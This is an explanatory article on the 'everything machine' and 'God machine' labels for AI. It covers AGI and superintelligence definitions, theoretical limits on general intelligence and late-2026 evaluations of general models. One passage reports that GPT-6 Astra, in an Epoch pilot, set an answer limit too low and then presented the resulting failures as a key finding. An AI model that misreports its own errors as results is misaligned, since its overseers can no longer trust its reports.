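# The "Everything Machine" and the "God Machine": One AI System, the Singularity and the Expected Inflection Point

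## What people mean by an "everything machine" and a "God machine"

An "everything machine" is an artificial intelligence (AI) product that its makers present as able to do any task. A "God machine" is an imagined AI whose knowledge and power so far exceed those of humans that people describe it in religious terms. Both are nicknames, used mostly by critics, and neither has an agreed definition. (In moral philosophy, "God machine" is also the name of a separate thought experiment by Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson.) AI companies prefer the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" for what they hope to build. All these names are tied to the expectation that AI progress will reach a turning point, after which a single system will do everything far better than people and remake the world.

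The two nicknames emphasize different parts of that expectation. "Everything machine" is about how many different jobs one product can take on, while "God machine" is about how much the system could know and how far it could change the world, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

### The critics' labels

Karen Hao, a journalist, wrote *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (June 2025), Hao criticised AI companies' marketing, saying that they develop a technology "that they position as an everything machine that can do anything". For example, Hao said the companies suggest that people can use ChatGPT as a therapist, although it has no licence, produces medical misinformation and has reinforced self-harming behaviour in some users. Hao also said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief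 executive, first compared the company's models to junior partners at a law firm and later to more senior colleagues. On this reading, marketing a product as both therapist and lawyer encourages employers to use it instead of hiring a person.

Jürgen Geuter, a critic of the technology industry who writes as tante, credited Hao with coining the term, "as far as I know", in *Karen Hao's "Everything Machines"*. He added that an ordinary tool solves a particular problem in a particular way, so a buyer can see when it has failed. The industry instead frames AI as a solution in itself, and this claim is very hard to refute because any failure can be blamed on the user's prompt or the size of the company's data centre. Nielsen (2025), in *Friction and not being touched*, also reported Geuter's worry that if AI solves everything, "you never have to acknowledge anyone else ever again".

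Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, makes a similar complaint about the term "artificial intelligence". In the KQED podcast episode *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she said that ever since John McCarthy coined the term in 1955, people have used it to sell "some magic do-everything technology", first for research funding, then for US defence money and now for venture capital. Bender (2026) lists the kinds of programs called AI: those that calculate the shape of a protein, choose a move in chess or Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of a face, and generate text or pictures. Someone who hears that "AI" did all these things may well imagine that one machine did them. Her warning about the word is fair, but it is weaker as an objection to recent general models, since a single model can now do several of the jobs on her list.

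The religious label has a scholarly source in a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of that paper, Jaiswal (2025) quotes their charge that the "quest to create a superior being akin to a machine-god" has produced present-day systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe". By "unscoped" they mean that nobody has specified what the system is for. They argue that engineers test a product against its intended uses. A system meant for any task has no list of intended uses, so nobody can design tests to show where it is safe. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they call artificial general intelligence "an imagined system" and contrast it with systems that have specific applications.

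Gebru and Torres's argument about testing has some force, though perhaps less than they want. An employer also hires people without a complete list of the tasks they will be given, and relies on work samples and close supervision. Testing a general system is certainly harder than testing a thermostat, but it is not impossible. Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of such systems to eugenics, through seven ideologies that they abbreviate as TESCREAL. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether that abbreviation explains anything, but the argument about testing does not depend on the answer.

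Gebru has since combined the two labels. In an interview published before the 2026 India AI Impact Summit by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Gebru described the present approach as an attempt to do everything at once and "create a digital machine god", and also as "one giant model for everything". Gebru's example was Whisper, an OpenAI model that both transcribes and translates speech. Older speech recognition made mistakes, Gebru said, but it did not invent passages. Whisper turned a remark about a man wearing a necklace into a statement that he had held "a terror knife" and killed people, and doctors use the model to write up patient notes. Gebru gave no rate for such errors, so the example shows that a new kind of failure exists but not how common it is. Whisper is also a weak example of a machine god, since it does only two closely related tasks. Gebru's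 concern here is the breadth of the model, and the religious language adds little to it.

Hao's usage is also loose. In Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao*, Hao described artificial general intelligence as a theoretical system "akin to a human or what some people colloquially call an AI God". That description covers two very different systems.

### The builders' own words

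OpenAI's founding definition of artificial general intelligence is more sober: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It comes from the company's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. "Most" allows for work that people still do better, and "economically valuable" excludes work that nobody pays for. "Outperform" sets no margin, so a narrow win would count. The definition also refers to "systems" rather than a single system.

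OpenAI has also used other definitions. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which measures intelligence and doesn't mention work. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, set the threshold at AI that can create $100 billion in profits. OpenAI could therefore meet its three definitions in different years. A very intelligent system might be too expensive to earn that profit, while a moderately intelligent one with a billion customers might earn it early.

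Altman's looser remarks came closer to the critics' caricature. In a 2023 interview with the *Financial Times* he called the goal "magic intelligence in the sky", a phrase quoted in The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"*. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Reveals ChatGPT's Vision of 'Magic Intelligence in the Sky'* reports that in the same interview he said ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E were not really the company's products but "channels" into a single one. So Altman, as well as the critics, described one system behind many services. The newspaper's own article blurred the levels of ability. Its headline was *OpenAI chief seeks new Microsoft funds to build ‘superintelligence’*, but its opening sentence described the aim as software "as intelligent as humans".

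Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups and co-author of the annual *State of AI Report*, had supplied the most openly religious phrase in April 2023. In a *Financial Times* essay calling for caution, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), Hogarth warned that such a system "could be a force beyond our control or understanding". A three-letter acronym did not do justice to it, Hogarth wrote, "so I will refer to it as what it is: God-like AI". Hogarth described a superintelligent computer that develops autonomously, understands its surroundings without supervision and "can transform the world around it". This description focuses on the computer's autonomy and effect on the world, and hardly covers the range of jobs it could do.

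Not everyone in the industry likes this way of talking. According to an Associated Press story on TribLive, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast, while promoting Meta's own AI venture, that colleagues who speak of building "one true AI" sound as if they think they are "creating God or something". Altman's recent official language is more guarded too. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wants to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible and warns against a future in which a few companies control superintelligence and hold the power that comes with it, but he defines neither term.

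### Four terms that recur

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. The AI Now Institute dates the term to 1997, when it was used in contrast to "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules within one narrow field. Its meaning has never been settled. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, sorts the existing definitions into a taxonomy and finds that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which Blili-Hamelin wrote with a larger group, argues that the term has mired the field in controversy instead of giving it a shared goal. A claim that AGI is near, or already here, means little unless the speaker says which definition they are using.

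Superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. AGI only has to match human performance. Critics as well as believers use the word "God-like" for superintelligence. For example, O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues against the idea that a "God-like" superintelligence is inevitable.

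An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI even faster, until years of progress fit into months or less. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by a sceptic, explains the worry with an example from nuclear physics. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists asked whether the heat might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. They understood the laws of nuclear reactions well enough to calculate that it would not. The similar question for AI is whether its improvement would sustain itself, but nobody has laws of comparable quality to calculate the answer. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* forecasts that AI doing AI research, which is at least the beginning of the loop, will determine the pace of progress within the next few years.

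"Singularity" is the loosest of the four terms. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot defines it in a common way, as the moment when digital systems surpass human intelligence and so set off an intelligence explosion. Other writers use it to mean a point beyond which the future can't be predicted, or change that keeps accelerating.

### Five claims in one story

As of December 2026, the strongest public AI models work as agents that carry out long chains of steps on their own, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard for AI in 2025. The chatbots of 2023 are therefore a poor basis for judging the claims below.

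The expectation behind the two nicknames contains five claims:

1. One system does every task. This is what Hao says the companies are selling.
2. It far exceeds humans. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires this; OpenAI's charter asks only that the systems outperform people.
3. It stands alone, with no rival of similar strength. Zuckerberg's "one true AI" is a jibe at this belief.
4. It arrives through a sharp turn, so that the years after look nothing like a continuation of the years before.
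5. It transforms everything, from the economy to the conditions of human life. Hogarth built this into the description of God-like AI.

Most popular accounts group these properties together, but a system could easily have some and lack the rest. An assistant that handled every request as well as an average clerk would surpass few people. A program could also be far better than every living mathematician but useless in most other fields, such as running a shop.

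A stricter check is to remove one claim at a time and ask whether the other four could still hold. A machine that was far better than any human at science and engineering, but hopeless at nursing and shopkeeping, could still remake the world through its inventions. A machine that never exceeded an average worker, but did every job at a hundredth of the wage, would make the economy unrecognisable within a few years. Three rival laboratories might reach the same godlike system in the same month, so there would be more than one. Forty years of steady improvement might lead to it with no sharp turn. Or its owners might build it overnight but keep it locked in a laboratory out of fear, and the world outside would carry on much as before.

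The claims are logically independent, but one could lead to another. A system far better than people at AI research might bring about the sharp turn, and the sharp turn might give its owner a lead that no rival could close. Each of those steps needs its own evidence, and people on both sides skip them. A critic who shows that ChatGPT is a poor therapist weakens the claim about breadth, but not the claim about mathematical or scientific superiority. An enthusiast who points to a model's successes in mathematics supports the claim about superiority without showing that the model is good at everything else.

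The probability that all five claims are true also depends on how strongly they are linked, and it can't be higher than the probability of the least likely claim. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the first claim an 80% chance, and each later claim an 80% chance if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the first claim made the other four certain, the chance would be 80%. Two people can therefore agree about how capable a single machine will become but give very different odds of a God machine, because they disagree about how strongly the claims are linked.

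## Can one machine do every task?

People who call a machine "general" can mean three things. A computer is general if it can run any program that somebody writes for it. A learner is general if it could master any task, given enough experience. A trained system is general if it already does most tasks well. Computers have been able to run any program since the 1940s, so an everything machine also has to do tasks without somebody writing a program for each one.

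### The universal computer and the General Problem Solver

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described the universal computer, which can imitate any other computing machine step by step, given a description of that machine and its input. A laptop can do the same within the limits of its memory, so it can both edit text and play chess. But somebody must supply the programs, and for decades nobody knew how to write one that could diagnose pneumonia.

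Turing's work also shows that no machine can do literally every task. No program can tell correctly, for all other programs, whether they will eventually stop or run for ever. People can't do this either, and companies selling AI don't promise it.

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon tried to build a program that could solve problems in general. Their General Problem Solver compared the current state of a problem with the goal, looked for an important difference between them and chose an operation that would reduce it. It could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. But a person first had to translate each new problem into the program's formal language, which was often most of the work. This meant listing the objects, the permitted moves and the differences that each move could reduce. The program also had to search through possible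 sequences of moves, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten moves available at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty steps.

According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), researchers at the time mostly blamed the General Problem Solver's failure on how the program was built. Few asked whether a general problem solver without a body was a sensible goal, so researchers kept pursuing it. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have since removed much of the difficulty that made the program fail, because they learn from huge amounts of text and users can describe problems in ordinary English.

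### A formula for universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed an exact measure of a general agent in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks an action after any history of observations and rewards, and μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum Σ runs over every environment a computer could simulate. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's overall score.

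The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments far more weight than complicated ones. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that is perfect in the simple environment and useless in the complicated one therefore scores 128 times as much as an agent with the opposite abilities. This is an odd way to rate an everything machine, because a setting like a hospital ward takes many bits to describe and so counts for very little. The exact weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K.

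More basically, no program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short second program could use it to search for a string with a complexity of more than a million bits and print the first one it found. That second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would be a complete description of a string that has no description under a million bits. This is a contradiction, so a program that computes K for every string can't exist.

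Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, achieves the highest possible Υ. At each step it considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward across all of them. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and some of them run for ever without producing anything. Turing's result means that no general method can identify those programs. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and stops each one after a fixed time. Each extra bit of length doubles the work, so with a limit of 100 bits it would have to consider about 10³⁰ programs at every step.

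AIXI shows what the best possible learner would do if computation were free. It's no evidence that a real machine can come close.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem also seems to rule out general learners. David Wolpert and William Macready proved it for search methods in 1997. Its counterpart for learning from examples is that if every possible pattern is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen.

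A small example shows why. A shop has received a delivery on each of the last five days, and a learner has to guess whether one will arrive on each of the next three. If 1 means a delivery and 0 means none, there are 2³ = 8 possible futures. A sensible learner expects the deliveries to continue and guesses 1, 1, 1, while an eccentric one guesses 0, 1, 0. The table shows how many days each learner gets right.

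| What happens | Guess 1, 1, 1 | Guess 0, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other guess would also average 1.5, because exactly half of the futures match it on each day. The five earlier deliveries make no difference, since all eight futures are consistent with them.

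But the futures are not equally likely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the deliveries continue, and the other seven futures share the remaining 10% equally. The sensible learner will then get about 2.83 days right on average, and the eccentric one about 1.06. Real data have a lot of this kind of structure. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually belong to the same object, sentences follow grammar, and the same physics holds in every kitchen. Most of the patterns that the theorem counts are random noise. Fewer than one in a million long strings of 0s and 1s have a description more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. A learner can predict that noise badly and still handle a very wide range of real-world tasks.

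Legg and Hutter make a similar assumption by giving simple environments more weight. This weighting is why one agent can have a higher Υ than another, whatever the theorem implies about the unweighted average.

### The case for specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, draw a stronger conclusion from the theorem. They argue that any definition of AGI that covers every computable task is unachievable, because a machine that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They are right about that extreme case, but the calculation assumes that nothing learned from one task could help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. It hurts when the tasks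 compete for the model's capacity, an effect called negative transfer. Experiments must determine how often each happens.

Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that humans are general. They say that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of this argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real brains can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

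Both sides can be right, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could do with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it does with limited ones. The dispute also matters less for an everything machine than it may seem, because a product that covered only the small share of possible tasks that humans can do would already deserve the name.

They want researchers to pursue "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. This goal is at least as ambitious in scope as the one in OpenAI's charter, which covers only most economically valuable work. Their disagreement with the AGI camp is over whether a system should know its tasks in advance or learn them quickly, and whether a single model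 should do them all. The 2025 paper against AGI as a north-star goal had already urged researchers to prefer specific goals, though it focused more on who chooses the goals and whom they serve.

Goldfeder and colleagues' best example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers chose both its training and its structure for that one job, and it set a new standard of accuracy. An AI that had to "fold proteins *and* fold laundry", they argue, would not match such a specialist at proteins unless it specialized internally. Some large language models already do this by sending each piece of text to a few specialized groups of parameters, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite them as evidence for their view. But a customer who buys such a model still buys one product, however its designers divided up the inside. The same is true of a general model that calls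 AlphaFold when it needs a protein structure. The case for specialists is therefore quite strong if "one machine" means a single uniform network, but a single system that takes any request could be built through specialization.

### Is general intelligence mathematically impossible?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), arguing that no machine will ever achieve AGI, because human intelligence comes from a complex system that mathematics can't adequately model.

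The technical core of their argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over a long stretch of one history equals the average over all possible histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the rounds loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 rounds, the expected fortune is about 130 times the original stake, but the typical player has about 0.5% of the stake left, so the average is a very poor predictor of a single player's result.

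They add that machine learning picks the model with the smallest average error on past examples. That small error guarantees good results later only if new cases come from the same distribution. They argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so new cases never come from the same distribution and the guarantee always fails.

Landgrebe and Smith consider two theoretical objections. The first relies on a theorem that a neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy, so some network must be able to imitate intelligent behaviour. They reply that the theorem proves only that such a network exists, not that training would find it, and that it assumes a fixed function, while human behaviour keeps changing. The second objection is that the brain is a finite physical system, and a universal quantum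 computer could simulate any such system, according to a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch. They answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of activity in one brain.

These replies work against anyone who plans to copy a brain particle by particle, but they are much weaker against a machine that does the brain's work in some other way. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies correctly without containing any model of a bookkeeper. Losing a guarantee that a machine will succeed also doesn't prove that it will fail. People have no such guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain responds well to new, non-ergodic situations "without any preparation". As materialists,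 they think that some physical mechanism does this, so they would need to show why no artificial mechanism could.

They do make the testable prediction that models will fail on sequences of text absent from their training material. That prediction already looks doubtful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Nobody had written those solutions down before, so the model can't have copied them from its training data.

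### What test scores leave out

Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case when they criticise benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that developers use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after examining 138 problems that a strong model often failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference answers from memory. When a successor built with private code came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the older test, although the new problems were also longer and harder.

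Some of these flaws made models look better than they were, and others made them look worse. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a benchmark's failure doesn't show that models lack the ability it was meant to measure.

Raji and colleagues had raised a deeper problem in 2021, before ChatGPT. Their paper's title alludes to a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum of "everything in the whole wide world". It has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and when Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" he finds himself outside. They compared this museum with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language exercises, both of which researchers treated as tests of general ability. Researchers had mostly put together whatever tasks were easy to get, and had derived none of them from a theory of vision or language. A good score therefore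 showed ability on those tasks but did not support claims of general "visual understanding".

Models have changed greatly since then, but the point about finite lists still holds. GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate to focus on the fields where they expect frontier models to matter most. That is a sensible way to track valuable work, but a top score would not show that a model can do the many jobs outside the benchmark.

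### General models take on the specialists

Specialization does not always win. In robotics, dedicated systems are quickly losing ground to general models. In November 2026 language models held the top two places in an index run by Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control software, ahead of every system built specifically for robots, according to its report *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground also tracks the share of tasks that the best program can do reliably, meaning in at least four attempts out of five. On five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 25% to 43% within three months, after rising only eight points in the whole previous year. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and a set of brushes. By the fifth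 attempt, the model had produced a remarkably good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

The specialists still win some contests. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, reported on RoboColiseum, a simulated robot competition that four leading general models entered. They did far better than dedicated robot programs at following instructions and understanding space. But on general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, all four finished behind Paimon, a program designed for robot control. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it perfectly with both hands once the testers told it to hold the handles. One sentence of advice was enough to correct the grip, which suggests that some of the specialists' advantage may not last.

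The evidence from biology is more mixed. In *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, Linford (2026) describes OpenAI's report that 35 of 322 proteins (about 11%) designed with its general-purpose GPT-6.2 model attached to their targets in the laboratory. This shows that a general model can do specialist work, but not that it does the work better than dedicated protein-design software. For now, biologists often seem to use general models alongside specialist tools, not in place of them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised tools like AlphaFold. They use the language models for jobs that include reading the literature, writing and coding.

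### Office work and housework

OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as something close to an everything machine, with the slogan "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you. Fast." Some of the results in the announcement support this. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. But the slogan was not yet true by OpenAI's own figures, since Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes a task.

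Even a model's professional skills are uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The model scored 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on GDPx, but Kan and colleagues still called it bad at software engineering.

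Epoch AI has also tried the models on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders marked the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Even so, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Models generally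 did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment.

The November round tested six newer models, with similar results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, even though they included the two models at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index. Bogaart and colleagues report that one of the six, Claude Fable 5.2, had set a record of 174 on that index.

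The models' failure on every task is a little less damning than it sounds. Epoch removes tasks the models have mastered, so the test will always understate what they can do. It had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The test also covers the work of only one small research organisation, whose standards for prose and graphics may be higher than those of many offices.

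AI is further behind in physical work. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice sessions and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. This set-up tests learning as well as existing skill, so it comes fairly close to measuring the ability that Goldfeder and colleagues want measured.

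Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, in 41. Success varied enormously between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal when it had nothing to carry. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. GPT-6.2 models can help design a working protein but can't yet get a robot to load a washing machine, which illustrates Goldfeder and colleagues' point well, though they expected the protein work to suffer too.

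A model can also perform worse when it controls a robot than its written answers suggest. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written version, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. The small model Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The situations were designed to provoke failures, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. It does show that a model's performance in text is poor evidence of how well it will control a robot.

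Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, suggests a name for this condition in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

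At the end of 2026, a single model can make a serious attempt at almost any task on a computer, and it does many of them at an expert's level. It is much less dependable when a task calls for judgment about what matters, and in physical work it can be flawless at one job and useless at the next. So no single system does every task today, even if "every task" means only the tasks that people do. Nothing in the mathematics rules out a future system that does all of those, because the theorems exclude only a machine that is good at every conceivable task, which no customer needs.

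## Bostrom's superintelligence and the comparison with a god

The second of the five claims is that the machine will far exceed humans. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in almost every field. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it does only one thing. A machine that did everything slightly better than people wouldn't qualify either, because its advantage would be too small. The definition doesn't specify how large the margin must be, so two people could accept it and still disagree about whether a particular system qualified.

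Bostrom (1997) had earlier defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, general wisdom and social skills. Under this definition, the intellect could be one computer, "a number of interconnected computers" or even brain tissue grown in a laboratory. In the journal version of the paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, or by about 2033. None of these definitions requires a superintelligence to be a single machine or to be benevolent.

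### Three ways to exceed a human

Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence, which differ in speed, numbers and quality of thought. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, compares them to the ways one baker can outdo another, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A copy of a human mind running on a computer at 10,000 times its natural speed could do the thinking for a four-year doctorate in about three and a half hours. But if the doctorate depended on a chemical reaction that takes an hour, the wait would seem to last almost fourteen months.

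Bostrom argues for such speeds on the grounds that computer components work about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster. Those ratios don't translate directly into faster thought, since a brain makes up for its slow neurons by using tens of billions of them at once. Wilks (2019), a lecture on the dangers of AI, raises the more basic doubt that speed may have little to do with intelligence, because recognising a pattern depends on a reliable way of finding things in a large memory. This is a good reason to doubt that a faster chip would make a stupid program clever, but it is a weaker objection to a copied human mind, which would already have a working memory system.

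A collective superintelligence is a large group of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. A million copies of a competent programmer could be one, if they divided up a huge software project well. This form suits work that splits into parts, but it helps much less in the reading guide's example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who thinks ten times as fast will find the fact ten times as soon, but ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one.

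Human science may also be a discouraging example. One commenter on the guide had counted important discoveries and estimated that their number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. The count is unpublished, so these figures are only suggestive. The commenter blamed poor organisation, because researchers can't read or absorb most of what their colleagues produce. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought that the easy discoveries had been made first. The original graphene experiment was fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but each later one had been harder. The explanation matters for machines because copies of one program might share their findings much better than scientists do, but they would face the same increasingly hard problems.

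A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, even if it's no faster than they are. Bostrom compares this to the difference between humans and other animals. A thousand chimpanzees given a thousand years would not draft an employment contract. The human limit is a practical one because, in theory, a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program step by step, including a superintelligent one. At one step a second, the billion billion steps that a modern AI chip can do within an hour would take that person about 32 billion years, and the person wouldn't need to understand the result.

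Bostrom thinks that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so the differences between them matter most at the start. The general models of late 2026 already have some features of each form. They write far faster than people, their owners can run many copies at once, and they have helped solve problems that mathematicians had long failed to solve. They still don't meet Bostrom's definition, because they make poor decisions about research and can't load a washing machine.

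This uneven profile makes it hard to rank minds from low to high. The usual ranking puts "narrow" AI below humans and superintelligence above them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a paper on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's website, criticises this ranking, noting that it puts narrow systems below people even when the systems do their particular task better than people do. The best-known argument that a machine could be vastly more powerful than humans depends on a ranking of this kind.

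### The argument from apes and humans

The argument has four premises:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same basic structure. The human brain is about three times as large, and the two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago.
2. This fairly modest difference gave humans their dominance over other animals.
3. All humans, from the least to the most able, fall within a narrow band on any scale that also includes chimpanzees and mice.
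4. The human brain is nowhere near the limit of what a mind could be.

Supporters conclude that a machine only slightly more intelligent than the cleverest human could be vastly more powerful than humanity, much as humanity is far more powerful than chimpanzees.

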